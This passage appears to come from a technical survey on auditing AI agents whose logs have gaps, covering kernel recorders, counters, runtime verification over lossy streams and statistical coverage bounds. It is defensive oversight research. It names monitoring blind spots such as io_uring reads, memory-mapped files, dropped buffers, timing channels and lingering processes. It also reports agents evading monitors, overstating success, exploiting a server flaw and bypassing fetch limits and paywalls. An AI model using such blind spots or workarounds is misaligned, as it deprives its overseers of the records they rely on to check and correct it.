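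| AgentLoupe | Process starts, file opens and writes, network operations, model traffic | Processes linked by descent, files or network connections | Rate of missed links not measured | 4.5 to 8.0% |

The slowdowns come from different tasks and machines, so they are not a ranking, but all are small enough for routine use.

An auditor might be able to use such a recorder to show that report.py never opened payroll.csv, but the experiments are weak evidence for that use. In each one, the researchers arranged a known sequence of events and checked that the recorder found it. A negative claim depends on how often the recorder misses an event, which none of the three papers measured. Agent-Warden's 120 successes all came from one scripted sequence of operations it was designed to record.

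Agent-Warden is known to miss file operations through io_uring, a Linux interface that lets a program queue many requests without making a separate system call for each. It also misses access to memory-mapped files, which a program reads as if they were part of its own memory. Its record alone therefore supports only the claim that no process linked to the agent read payroll.csv by an ordinary read call. An engineer could close much of this gap by switching off io_uring on the agent's machine and recording file opens as well as reads, since a program normally has to open a file before mapping it.

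A recorder can also lose events it was built to catch. All three recorders pass events from the kernel to an ordinary program through a buffer, which can overflow during a burst of activity. An auditor needs a count of dropped events, which must be zero to support a negative claim. Agent-Warden's marks on files can disappear when the machine restarts or runs short of memory, and Agent-Warden would then not link a later reader of those files to the agent. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel is trustworthy and that the agent has no control over it, but an agent with administrator rights might stop the recorder.

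For negative claims, mistaken links matter less than missing ones. When a process ends, Agent-Warden links it to its parent whether or not the parent used its output. This can raise a false suspicion about the parent, but it can't hide anything the agent did. Settings that reduce clutter can hide what the agent did. AgentLoupe lets users expire old marks and exclude noisy items, and an auditor can't claim that nothing happened in a place that was excluded from recording.

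### Counters and single-use tokens

Some negative claims need no log of the run. If an event always leaves a mark that nobody can remove, and an auditor later looks for the mark and finds none, the event did not occur. This reasoning covers every route that would have left the mark, including routes nobody thought of, so the auditor doesn't need to list them. But the auditor must show that the mark is unavoidable and permanent.

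A transaction counter is a simple case. Suppose the company's mail provider numbers every message it accepts from the company's account, and the count was 4,310 both before and after the run. Then the provider accepted no messages from the account between those two readings, no matter who tried to send one. This holds if every accepted message raises the count, the count never goes down, and nobody under audit can set it.

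A counter that has moved can still be useful. If the count rose by one and a faithful gateway log shows one accepted message, the log is missing no messages from that account, and the auditor can claim that the account sent *exactly* one. An incomplete log can never establish this on its own. If the count rose by two, someone sent a message that the log lacks, but the counter cannot show who sent it or what it said. The counter also doesn't cover messages sent through a different provider.

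Single-use tokens work in a similar way. Suppose the gateway refuses any outside email without a token from the approval service and marks each token as spent when it sends the message. If the only token issued for the run is still unspent at the end, no outside email went through the gateway. That no other token was issued is also a negative claim, so the approval service needs a complete record of the tokens it issued, but this is a single list kept in one place. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness count the uses of each approval, which relies on the harness to count correctly, whereas here the gateway enforces the limit.

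An unspent token does not prove that the agent never tried to send anything. The gateway may have refused an attempt, for example because the address was malformed, and left the token unspent.

### Comparing the state before and after

An auditor can also compare snapshots of a system taken before and after the run. For files, the usual method is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. If customers.csv has the same hash in both snapshots, its contents are for practical purposes identical.

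Matching hashes show that the file ended as it began, but not that the agent never wrote to it, because the script could have replaced the contents and then restored them. Another program might have read the wrong data in the few seconds between. The hashes also can't show whether the agent read the file, since reading doesn't change its contents.

File timestamps add some evidence about whether a file was written to. A program can set a file's modification time to any value, so an old modification time proves little. Linux also keeps a change time, which it updates when the contents change and which ordinary programs cannot set directly. An unchanged change time is therefore better evidence that nobody wrote to the file, although an administrator could fake one by setting the system clock back. An old access time is weak evidence that nobody read the file, because many systems do not update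 access times at every read.

End-state comparison works best for claims about lasting results. A trustworthy inspection of the final state settles claims such as "no customer record is missing" and "the agent left no new user accounts on the server", regardless of what happened during the run. Small changes in wording can turn these into claims about what happened during the run. The inspection would not support "the agent never created a user account", because the agent could have created an account, used it and deleted it.

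### Actions that leave no lasting mark

Many of the actions that worry people most leave nothing for an inspection to find. Examples include reading a confidential file and sending a copy of it elsewhere, which leaves the original unchanged and puts the copy on a machine the auditor may never see. Actions that the agent reversed often leave no trace either, such as creating and then deleting a temporary file, or granting and then withdrawing a permission. Failed attempts may also leave no trace, even though an investigator may care a great deal that the agent tried.

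A few actions can escape both inspection and a kernel recorder. Cui and colleagues mention programs that communicate through the timing of their actions, for example by pausing for longer or shorter intervals. Such a program can pass on information without writing a file or opening a connection, and Agent-Warden would not detect it.

For these actions, an auditor needs either a record made at the time or a restriction that made them impossible. The company has to set up the logging or the restriction before the run starts.

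## Claims that allow for everything the agent could have done unseen

Suppose nobody recorded which files report.py opened, but its account could open only the files in one folder, called reports. The auditor can't say which of those files the script read, but can say that it read nothing outside the folder. If payroll.csv is stored elsewhere, the script didn't read it. The auditor can conclude this without a record of the 40 seconds by knowing the limit on what could have happened during them and assuming the worst within that limit.

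### Filling the gaps

An auditor makes an over-approximate claim in three steps:

1. Find every gap in the log.
2. Fill each gap with every behavior that was possible there, including none.
3. Assert only what is true in all the resulting histories.

The real history is one of the results, so anything true of every result is true of the real history. H(L) would be the ideal set, but nobody can write down exactly what a script might have done. The auditor therefore uses a larger set that is easier to describe, such as "any reads of files in the reports folder, in any number and order".

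Allowing for everything the agent could have done unseen prevents the auditor from asserting some true claims, as do impossible histories in H(L). Suppose report.py opened only customers.csv. Then the agent read only notes.txt and customers.csv, but the auditor cannot assert this, because in some of the histories the script also opened other files in the folder. Program analysts accept the same limitation. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015) describes a sound analysis as one whose result covers every possible execution of a program. An analysis is precise to the degree that it excludes behavior that never occurs.

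An under-approximation contains only histories that could have happened, but it may leave some out, including the real one. The simplest example contains only L, the history in which nothing went unlogged. Many monitors use this example implicitly. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that standard runtime verification treats a fact as false if it is missing from the record, which amounts to assuming that nothing happened in the gaps. The monitors that Kekatos and colleagues ran on agent benchmarks read only messages, tool calls and tool results, so a script's unlogged actions could not affect their verdicts. A claim can safely be checked against L alone only if it stays true whatever unlogged events are inserted, so an under-approximation supports positive claims but not negative ones.

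An auditor can state a lower and an upper bound together, by saying that the agent read at least the files in the log and at most those files plus the contents of the reports folder.

### Tracking the possible states

The claim that the agent sent no customer data out after reading it is a good test of the method, because one unlogged transmission could make it false. Since the log doesn't record what messages contain, the auditor checks a slightly stronger claim: that the agent sent nothing at all out of the company after reading customer data. An automaton, which moves between a fixed number of states as events arrive, can follow this claim with three states:

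- N: the agent has not read any customer data.
- R: the agent has read customer data and has sent nothing out since.
- S: the agent has read customer data and then sent something out.

A read moves the automaton from N to R, and a transmission moves it from R to S. A transmission in state N changes nothing. No event leads out of S, because a transmission cannot be undone. The run starts in N, and entry 2 moves it to R.

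At entry 3 the auditor no longer knows which state the automaton is in, so the auditor keeps the set of all states that some filling of the gap could lead to. If the script had network access, it may have sent nothing, which leaves the automaton in R, or sent something, which moves it to S. There are infinitely many ways to fill the gap, but they all end in one of these two states, so the auditor only has to keep {R, S}. If the script could read files but not send anything, every filling ends in R.

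| After entry | Network access during the script | No network access during the script | No access during the script, but it left a process running and access then returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Read customers.csv | {R} | {R} | {R} |
| 3. Run report.py | {R, S} | {R} | {R} |
| 4. Approval | {R, S} | {R} | {R, S} |
| 5. Email to the manager | {R, S} | {R} | {R, S} |
| 6. End of run | {R, S} | {R} | {R, S} |
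| Verdict on the claim | Undecidable | Sound | Undecidable |

In the first case, nothing later in the log can reduce {R, S} to {R}, because an approval and an internal email change neither state. The forty seconds of network access therefore make the claim undecidable for the whole run, unless another record, such as a complete firewall log, shows that nothing was sent out.

In the second case, "no network access" also has to rule out indirect transmission. A script that cannot open a connection may still be able to save a file in a folder that another program copies to an outside service.

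In the last case, the company cuts off the network only while the script runs. If the script leaves a process running, that process can send data from the moment access returns until the end of the run. The gap therefore lasts as long as the process does, even though entry 3 gives a duration of 40 seconds.

An engineer can close this gap by stopping leftover processes. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a shell for agents that ends every process a command started when that command ends. In tests on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 86 of the 267 runs failed. In 21 of those, the task needed a background process, such as a server, that the shell had stopped.

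### Data inside report.pdf

Customer data may leave the company even when the claim is sound. The script probably put some of it into report.pdf, and the manager might forward that file to a supplier the next day. Forwarding it would not change any event in the agent's run. The automaton tracks only events, and data can move from one file to another without an event that identifies the data.

This matters within a run too. Suppose entry 5 had sent report.pdf to an outside client, and the auditor's automaton counted only transmissions of customers.csv. The automaton would stay in R even though the data had left under another name. The auditor avoids this mistake by counting anything sent out, but this also counts harmless messages.

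Flowsh uses a more precise over-approximation. Each file has a label listing who may read it, and anything a command writes gets the combined restrictions of everything the command opened. If a command opens one file that Alice, Bob and Carol may read and another that Bob, Carol and Dan may read, only Bob and Carol may read its output. A recorder in the operating system's kernel lists the files each command opens and counts every file opened for reading as fully read. In the customer report example, if the script had opened customers.csv, report.pdf would inherit that file's restrictions even if no customer data ended up in the report.

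To avoid losing records, the shell also pauses the command when the recorder's buffer is three-quarters full, which leaves time to empty the buffer. If a record is lost anyway, the shell assumes that the command may have read any file and gives the output the most restrictive label.

Tracking files and network connections doesn't cover everything an agent discloses. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) proposes proofs that an agent uses only the capabilities it has declared, such as reading files or connecting to the network. An agent that mentions someone's salary in an ordinary reply uses no capability at that moment, so the proof still holds. Metere lists this among the cases the method leaves to other safeguards.

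### Monitors for lossy event streams

Researchers in runtime verification have automated the tracking of possible states. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) starts with an automaton for a rule and a description of how events get lost. The description pairs each symbol the monitor can receive with the sequences of real events it might stand for. When a symbol arrives, the monitor follows all of those sequences from every state the automaton might be in, and the states they reach form the new set of possible states.

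The main example is a rule that a program must not change a list while going through its items. The possible events are c (start going through the list), n (take the next item) and u (update the list), and an n after a u breaks the rule. Suppose the program produces c, n, n, u, n, and the monitor receives "c, two lost events, u, n". Each lost event was either n or u, so there are four possible originals. All four end with u and then n, so the program certainly broke the rule. If the monitor had received "c, two lost events, u, u" instead, it could not have determined whether the program broke the rule, because the lost events might have been u and then n, which breaks it, or two n's, which don't.

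The monitor reports a violation only when no state except the error state remains in its set, so it never raises a false alarm. Kushwaha and colleagues prove that it detects every violation that any monitor without false alarms can detect.

They call such a monitor *complete*, and call a monitor *sound* if the rule can't have been broken when the monitor raises no alarm. Other researchers use these words the other way round. Smaragdakis (2016) noted that calling an analysis of a running program "sound" usually means that it warns only of real bugs, while calling an analysis of source code "sound" means that it catches every bug. The two uses are related. As Smaragdakis said in a lecture, "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder", because an analysis that is sound for a property is complete for its negation.

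An auditor who wants to show that an agent kept a rule needs the monitor that is sound in Kushwaha and colleagues' sense. They obtain it by changing their construction so that it raises an alarm as soon as the error state is in the set, even if other states are too. For the automaton above, where S is the error state, the two monitors compare as follows:

| Possible states at the end | Complete monitor | Sound monitor | Verdict on "nothing went out after the read" |
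|---|---|---|---|
| {R} | No alarm | No alarm | Sound |
| {R, S} | No alarm | Alarm | Undecidable |
| {S} | Alarm | Alarm | Refuted |

An auditor who reads the complete monitor's silence as proof of compliance will make a mistake in the middle row.

Kushwaha and colleagues tested the complete monitor on random sequences of events, using 26 published rules for the correct use of software libraries, and measured how many violations it still caught. On sequences of 5 to 10 events, it caught about 60 to 95 percent of violations, depending on the rule, when gaps were rare and short, and about 15 to 70 percent when gaps were frequent and long. The monitor always had the number of events in each gap, but an agent's log doesn't show how many events a shell command contained. A safety claim needs confirmation that a program kept a rule, and the experiment didn't measure how often the sound monitor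 could provide it.

### Ruling out some fillings with a model

The difference between the first two cases of the customer report came from one fact about the system, namely whether the script had network access. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, give a general method for using such facts. Their monitor has a model of the system, which describes the runs that are possible, and considers only those that match what it has observed. It then returns one of four verdicts:

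- True under the assumption: the rule holds in every matching run.
- False under the assumption: the rule fails in every matching run.
- Inconclusive: the rule holds in some matching runs and fails in others.
- Out of model: no run of the model matches the observations.

The algorithm keeps two sets of possible states, one for runs that satisfy the rule and one for runs that break it. When one set becomes empty, the monitor has a verdict. If both are empty, the model must be wrong.

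Cimatti and colleagues demonstrate the benefit with a model of a bottling line. A belt carries each bottle past three positions, and the rule requires any bottle at the last position to contain both ingredients. A monitor with the model can return "false" soon after a filling fault at the first position, because every run that remains possible breaks the rule, while a monitor without the model can return that verdict only when the faulty bottle reaches the last position.

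In the customer report, the model would include the assumption that nothing report.py started could connect to the outside. This rules out every filling that contains a transmission and leaves {R}. If a firewall log then showed an outside connection from the script, no run in the model would match the logs, and the verdict would be "out of model". An auditor who treated the network block as a fixed fact might miss the contradiction and publish a false claim.

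The monitor can detect a wrong assumption only if an observation contradicts it. If the block had failed and nothing had recorded the connection, the verdict would still be "true under the assumption". Evidence that a route was closed therefore has to come from a source other than the monitor.

### Gaps that nobody marked

Both methods require information about where events may be missing. *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) surveys the field and distinguishes eight ways a record can be deficient. Entry 3 is an example of the third kind, in which the monitor has information that events are missing, and where, but not how many. In the fourth kind, events are missing and nothing marks the gap, as when a library opens network connections that the agent's log does not record. None of the methods in the survey handles this kind.

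*Auditing a database under retention policies* (Lu, Miklau and Immerman, 2012) shows how much it matters whether audit records mark what has been removed. The paper considers companies that have to remove old personal data from these records. It compares redaction, which hides a value but shows that one existed, with expunction, which removes the whole record. In its example, Bob and Chris both once earned a salary of 10, and the company then redacts Bob's early salaries. When asked who ever earned 10, the system correctly returns Chris as a certain answer and Bob as a possible one. The company also expunges the record of Chris's time in the HR department. When asked who changed an employee's department, the system now wrongly names only Kate, although Jack had moved Chris out of HR, and the auditor can't tell from the answer that a name is missing.

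An auditor can deal with unmarked gaps by assuming, as H(L) does, that events on uncovered routes could be missing at any point in the log. Kushwaha and colleagues include a similar case, which they call silent drop loss, where any number of events of certain kinds may have vanished without trace before each recorded event. The monitor is given the kinds of event that could be missing, but it can't detect whether any are. The auditor has to supply the same information in the list of routes.

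Taleb and colleagues group the methods they survey into three families. The first replaces a gap with all its possible contents, usually summarized. The second adds operators or verdicts to the rule language to handle missing information. The third estimates the probability that the system kept the rule. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) describes an early example of the third family, a method that fills the gaps using a statistical model of the program.

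Taleb and colleagues find that the gap-filling methods are sound, meaning their definite verdicts are correct, but incomplete, because some verdicts are uncertain. They conclude that the statistical methods can't easily guarantee soundness or completeness, because an inaccurate model may give a wrong answer. This is a serious weakness in a search for agent misconduct, because a model fitted to ordinary runs will tend to fill the gaps with ordinary behavior.

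### Limits on what a shell command could do

Some agent software includes an explicit warning about the gap its shell tool leaves. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a description of a tool that does not track the files a command touches. The description lists the tool's side effects as "anything the command does", including network calls and software installation. Without further restrictions, an auditor would have to allow for any of these effects.

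Analyzing the script before it runs can narrow the gap. Metere's method does this for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. It goes through each script using summaries in place of real values. For example, a pattern might stand for all the file paths a variable could contain. This produces a set of effects that should include everything the script could do. If the skill's declared capabilities cover that set, the script cannot do anything undeclared, whatever its input.

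If a script builds code as text and then executes it, the method assumes the code could have any possible effect. It assumes the same of any other program the script starts, unless someone has analyzed that program too. Metere accepts this limitation and argues that skills that need such features should not aim for the highest level of verification.

Another way is to confine the command and observe it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs each command in a container with networking disabled and traces its calls to the operating system. The system holds back the output until an approver sees a report of the effects and allows or blocks the command. If the approver blocks it, the system restores the container to its earlier state. Because the command has no network access, the auditor can rule out any filling in which it transmitted data outside, and the trace narrows down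 what it did inside the container.

Flowsh lets commands use the network but sends all their traffic through a proxy that checks the labels. It also holds back file changes until it has checked them against the company's policy, and asks the user about any that would break it. In the researchers' tests, this added at least about a third of a second to each command, and whole tasks took 17 to 34 percent longer.

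### Telling an informative bound from an empty one

A critic could object that such claims are always true because they contain no information. For example, "The script may have written any file the sandbox allows" would be true of every script run in that sandbox, whatever it did.

The objection holds for some bounds, but whether a bound is empty depends on the question. To test a bound, the auditor can suppose that the event the reader is worried about happened during the gap in the log. If the resulting history is still within the bound, the claim doesn't rule out that event. If it is outside, the auditor should be able to name what excludes it, such as a file permission or a network rule. The table applies this test to four possible bounds on report.py, with customers.csv inside the reports folder and payroll.csv outside it.

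| What the script could do | Rules out reading payroll.csv? | Rules out sending customer data out? |
|---|---|---|
| Read any company file and use the network | No | No |
| Read any company file, without network access | No | Yes |
| Read only the reports folder and use the network | Yes | No |
| Read only the reports folder, without network access | Yes | Yes |

The first bound is empty for both questions, and the last is informative for both. The second and third show why reporting that the script "ran in a sandbox" isn't enough. The second also leaves open whether payroll figures reached the manager, since the script could have copied them into report.pdf.

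An engineer can also check before a run whether a bound will be uninformative. Kushwaha and colleagues prove that a monitor can detect violations of a rule under a given kind of loss only if some sequence of symbols leaves the error state as the only possibility. A safety claim instead requires a log that excludes the error state. If the agent can read customer data and send things out unlogged at any time, even an empty log leaves every state in {N, R, S} possible, so no log can establish the claim. The engineer then knows to restrict the network or add a recorder, because more detail in the existing log won't help.

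Kim and colleagues measured the practical benefit of a tighter bound by comparing Flowsh with a simpler defense, which they call naive IFC (information-flow control). Naive IFC assumes that every shell command has read both confidential and untrusted data, and requests approval each time. Flowsh requests approval only when the files and connections it has recorded could make an action unsafe. On Terminal-Bench, each completed 181 of 267 runs, but naive IFC made 9.4 approval requests per completed task and Flowsh made 0.4. In a separate set of 19 attack scenarios with an ideal approver, no attack succeeded against either defense.

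Both defenses over-approximate what a command has read, but the simpler one gives every command the same bound, so its warnings don't help the user tell a dangerous command from a harmless one. Flowsh gets a tighter bound by recording more, without assuming that the agent behaves well.

### Analyses that name what they leave out

Developers of program-analysis tools have faced the problem of empty bounds for decades, and most have responded by giving up some soundness. Livshits and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they knew of no realistic tool for analyzing whole programs that didn't deliberately leave something out. Developers generally know how to cover a programming language's difficult features, by assuming that those features could do anything. They choose not to because the results would be too imprecise to use, or the analysis too slow.

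Livshits and colleagues call an analysis *soundy* if it over-approximates most features of a language but deliberately under-approximates a few that experts know are difficult. JavaScript's eval, which executes text as code, is a typical example. A practical analysis may treat eval as doing nothing unless it can determine the text in advance. Metere's rule instead treats such code as capable of anything.

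Metere's guarantee depends on an analysis that never misses an effect, and Metere proposes to build that analysis on existing tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep. If those tools are soundy, the guarantee has the same exceptions as they do. Metere's own implementation searches scripts for known patterns, so it could miss an effect produced in a way that no pattern describes. Anyone relying on the result would need a list of what the tool skips.

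A soundy claim is weaker than a claim that depends on an assumption. An auditor who assumes that the network was closed believes it was and can look for evidence, whereas an analysis that ignores eval leaves out something its developers know can happen. A soundy negative claim is therefore not sound in the sense used for logs, because some compatible histories may make it false. It can still be useful if the auditor states the exception with the claim, for example by saying that a claim based on the kernel recorder Agent-Warden covers only ordinary read calls.

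Naming an exception isn't enough if it applies almost everywhere. Livshits and colleagues criticize papers that call an analysis sound apart from certain features when nearly every real program uses those features. They ask researchers to explain what each omission could hide and to measure its effect on the programs they test, for instance by comparing the analysis with the programs' behavior when run. An auditor can similarly count the log entries an exception affects and check what could have happened at each. In the customer report, an exception for shell commands would affect only one entry in six, but that entry is the script, so the auditor would still need to check what the script could have done.

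## Claims based on partial coverage

A company may know roughly how large the gaps in an agent's log are even if it cannot close them or limit what could have happened in them. Suppose its engineers have found that the log records about nine in ten of the agent's actions, and an auditor reads the whole log without finding a violation, meaning an action that broke a rule. The claim that no violation occurred is still undecidable, because a history compatible with the log can include one in the missing tenth. But if there had been many violations, the log would probably have recorded at least one, and the auditor can calculate how probable this is if the missing tenth resembles the rest.

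### How many violations a log could miss

Let c be the coverage of violations, the probability that the log records a violation if one occurs. If K violations occurred and the log records each one independently of the others, it misses all of them with probability (1 − c)^K. When this probability is 5 percent or less, a log without violations lets the auditor rule out K or more violations at 95 percent confidence.

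| Coverage of violations (c) | Chance of missing a single violation | Smallest number ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 1 |

So a log that records nine violations in ten still can't rule out a single one. That takes a c of at least 0.95.

A 95% confidence level means that if K violations occurred, an auditor using this method will mistakenly rule them out at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the agent broke no rule, which also depends on how likely a violation was in the first place.

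Independence is a strong assumption, because one cause can produce many violations. If report.py sent 50 messages through a mail service that the log doesn't cover, the log would miss all 50. If an auditor thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the log covers whatever service a script uses, they should put the chance of missing all 50 at 10 percent, the same as for one message, but the formula would put it near zero. Counting causes, such as scripts or runs, is safer than counting individual actions.

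### Checking a random sample

An auditor with a million actions to check may read only a random sample. If a share p of all the actions are violations, the probability that n randomly chosen actions include none is (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An auditor who finds no violations in a random sample of 3,000 actions can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the violation rate is below about 0.1 percent.

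In a million actions, 0.1 percent is 1,000 violations. The earlier formula gives the same answer. An auditor who checks 3,000 of the million actions has a coverage c of 0.003, and the smallest number of violations they can rule out is again about 1,000. To rule out a single violation, the auditor would have to check 950,000 actions, so sampling saves almost no work when even one violation is unacceptable.

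Also, the auditor can only sample actions that are in the log. If the log contains 900,000 of the million actions, a sample of 3,000 clean entries limits the violations among those 900,000 to about 900 but provides no information about the other 100,000. Without other information about them, the auditor has to allow for all 100,000 being violations, which raises the limit for the whole million to about 100,900.

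### The probability that a violation occurred

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 runs and commits one violation in each of 1,000 of them, or 1 percent. If c is 0.9, the logs record 900 violations and miss 100. Provided the logs are faithful, the 99,000 runs without a violation also have logs without one. So 99,100 runs have logs that show no violation, and 100 of those runs, about 0.1 percent, had one anyway. If c is 0.2, the logs miss 800 violations, and the share is 800 in 99,800, or 0.8 percent. In that case, a log that shows no violation barely lowers the auditor's initial estimate of 1 percent.

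In general, let p be the probability of a violation before anyone reads the log (the prior), and let m be the probability that the log misses every violation in a run that has any. After a log without violations, the probability is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

With one violation per run, m is simply 1 − c.

| Prior | c = 0.9 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 8.2% |
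| 50% | 9.1% | 33% | 44% |

When c is 0.9, the confidence method cannot rule out a single violation, yet the probability of one in the first row is only 0.1 percent. These results are consistent because that low probability comes mostly from the prior, which was already small before the log reduced it about tenfold. An auditor who began at 50 percent, perhaps because a colleague had reported a leak, would still put the probability at 9 percent after reading the same log.

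The prior therefore needs its own evidence. For coding agents, some comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real sessions by the research organization Transluce. Severe cases of evading a monitor and of overstating success each appeared in about 2 percent of sessions. With a prior of 2 percent, the probability that a violation occurred when the log shows none is 0.2 percent if c is 0.9 and 1.6 percent if c is 0.2. But Zhang counted only the violations that the session records showed. If the records showed only half of all violations, the right prior would be nearer 4 percent.

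Small probabilities also add up across runs. If a company has 10,000 runs with no logged violations, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of an unrecorded one, it should expect about ten unrecorded violations.

### Random and non-random gaps

All these results depend on the coverage of violations, c, which can differ from the log's average coverage. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 900 through logged tools and 100 inside scripts whose actions are not logged. Average coverage is 90 percent. If an action in a script is as likely to be a violation as an action through a tool, c is also 0.9. If it is ten times as likely, more than half of the violations happen in scripts and c is only 0.47. If every violation happens in a script, c is zero and a log without violations is no evidence that the agent committed none.

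Average coverage can also understate how well a log covers dangerous actions. A software build may open thousands of harmless files that the log doesn't record, so average coverage is very low even if the log records most of the actions that could do damage.

These formulas require gaps to be random, meaning that an action's chance of going unrecorded doesn't depend on whether it is a violation. A logging service that keeps a randomly chosen tenth of all events meets this condition. A buffer that overflows during bursts of activity may not, because an agent that copies thousands of files it shouldn't touch also produces a burst. Gaps from scripts are even less likely to be random, because the agent decides when to run a script and what to put in it.

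There is evidence that agents change their route when something blocks them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by its Claude models on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee;
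- using URL-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

At least the last two are workarounds. They matter for coverage because companies often restrict and record actions at the same checkpoint, such as a mail gateway that blocks some messages and logs the rest. An agent that responds to a block by trying another route bypasses the checkpoint and, often, the log. Its violations can therefore be concentrated among its unlogged actions even if it doesn't intend to hide anything.

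Workarounds can also reduce the detail in a log without removing any entries. When an agent fetches a page through a shortened address, a log that keeps only the requested address shows the shortening service, not the site the agent reached.

Most of these cases were found by reviewing transcripts, so the agent's record contained them. They show that obstacles can change an agent's route, but not how often the new route is unlogged. The monitor evasion that Zhang counted has the same limitation.

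An auditor who can't assume that the gaps are random can still limit how many violations went unrecorded, if they can find the number of missing actions. In the example with 1,000 actions, the scripts took 100 of them, so at most 100 violations went unrecorded. That limit holds regardless of how the agent chose what to do in the scripts.

### Measuring coverage

Nian and colleagues define two measures that separate missing events from missing detail. The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions, out of all that occurred, for which the record preserves at least one field. For each of these covered actions, the record preserves some share of the fields needed to reconstruct the action's outside effect, and *record fidelity* is the average of those shares.

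In the customer report, suppose the relevant actions are file reads and emails, and report.py read seven files. The log has entries for two reads and one email out of ten actions, so the action coverage rate is 30 percent. However, the definitions allow one entry to count as a partial observation of several actions. An auditor could argue that entry 3 covers the script's seven reads because it names the program that made them, which would raise the rate to 100 percent. But record fidelity would be only 48 percent if reconstructing a read takes four fields and entry 3 supplies one of them, even with every necessary field present for the other three actions.

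The denominator is harder to determine because it includes actions that nobody recorded, which the log alone cannot count. Nian and colleagues set the coverage rate at 1 by convention when no relevant action occurred. An empty log may therefore have perfect coverage, because the agent did nothing relevant, or zero coverage, because the log missed every relevant action.

Their framework requires the rate to exceed a threshold, but they give no guidance on where to set it and list this among the paper's limitations. The formula above gives a threshold for one kind of claim. Ruling out a single violation at 95 percent confidence requires a rate of at least 0.95, and that is enough only if the log is as likely to record a violation as any other action and a reader recognizes every violation it records.

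Readers miss some violations. If the log contains 95 percent of violations, 90 percent of their entries include the detail that shows a rule was broken, and the reader recognizes 80 percent of those, then c, the share of all violations that the reader recognizes, is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.68.

Engineers can find the denominator for a limited set of runs by keeping a second record, such as the ledger that Dai and colleagues kept outside the harness's control. They can measure c more directly by staging violations and counting how many an auditor finds in the log. If they stage 59 violations and the auditor finds them all, c is at least 0.95 at 95 percent confidence, because 0.95^59 is just under 5 percent. If the auditor misses one, they need 93 staged violations in total to support the same figure. The result applies to real violations only if the staged ones resemble them, and engineers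 can't stage violations on routes that nobody has thought of.

### Estimating the total from two records

An auditor with two incomplete records of the same actions can estimate how many actions are missing from both. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

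Suppose one log contains 180 emails, another contains 150, and 135 emails are in both. Of the 150 in the second log, the first log caught 135, or 90 percent. If the first log catches the same share of all emails, its 180 are 90 percent of the total, and the total is 200. As a formula,

N = (first count × second count) / shared count = 180 × 150 / 135 = 200.

By the same reasoning, the second log's coverage is 135/180, or 75 percent. The two logs together contain 195 different emails, so about five are missing from both. Chance alone would usually change the estimated total of 200 by only a few emails.

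The method assumes that an email's chance of being in one log doesn't depend on whether it is in the other. Suppose a script sent another 100 emails through a service that neither log covers. The true total would be 300, but the three counts and the estimate would not change. The auditor would report 90 percent coverage for a log that contains 60 percent of the emails. This is the most likely failure with agents, because two recorders often miss the same actions. For example, OpenClaw's runtime log and transcript come from the same harness, so an action that bypasses the harness may be missing from both.

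If each log mainly records emails that the other misses, the estimate is too high. With 120 emails in one log, 100 in the other and 20 in both, the formula gives 600 emails, although there may be no more than the 200 in the two logs combined. Matching errors also distort the estimate. If the logs describe ten of the shared emails so differently that the auditor fails to match them, the shared count in the first example falls to 125 and the estimate rises to 216.

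Estimating coverage separately for each route reduces these errors when routes differ in coverage, but it cannot help with a route that appears in neither log. Capture-recapture also cannot measure the coverage of violations when the records contain none, because the formula then divides zero by zero. The auditor then has only the average coverage for all emails and has to argue that violations are no harder to record than other emails.

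### Estimating what happened in a gap

Coverage rates treat all missing actions alike. An auditor who knows how a program usually behaves, and what it did just before and after a gap, can estimate what happened in that particular gap. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) explains a method for this, which the two published with Stoller and other colleagues in 2011. They designed it for software whose monitor sometimes switches itself off because monitoring every event would take too much time.

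The method uses a hidden Markov model, which treats the program as moving between states that an observer cannot see. The model has a probability for each move from one state to another and, in each state, for each event the program might produce. A standard algorithm learns these probabilities from complete records of earlier runs. The method then works as follows:

1. While the monitor is on, each event updates the estimate of which hidden state the program is in. The event also moves the automaton that follows the rule.
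2. During a gap there are no events to use, so the model's own probabilities determine how the program moves and which events it probably produced. A second distribution gives the probability of each possible gap length.
3. After the gap, the method has a probability for every state of the automaton, and so a probability that the program has broken the rule.

In the customer report, the automaton for "nothing went out after the read" had two possible states after entry 3 if the script had network access: R, in which nothing had gone out, and S, in which something had. State estimation would assign a probability to each. In a very simple model, each operation by the script has a 0.1 percent chance of sending data out, and the script performed either 50 or 100 operations, with equal probability. The chance that it sent nothing is the average of 0.999^50 and 0.999^100, or 92.8 percent, so the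 probability that the automaton is in S is 7.2 percent.

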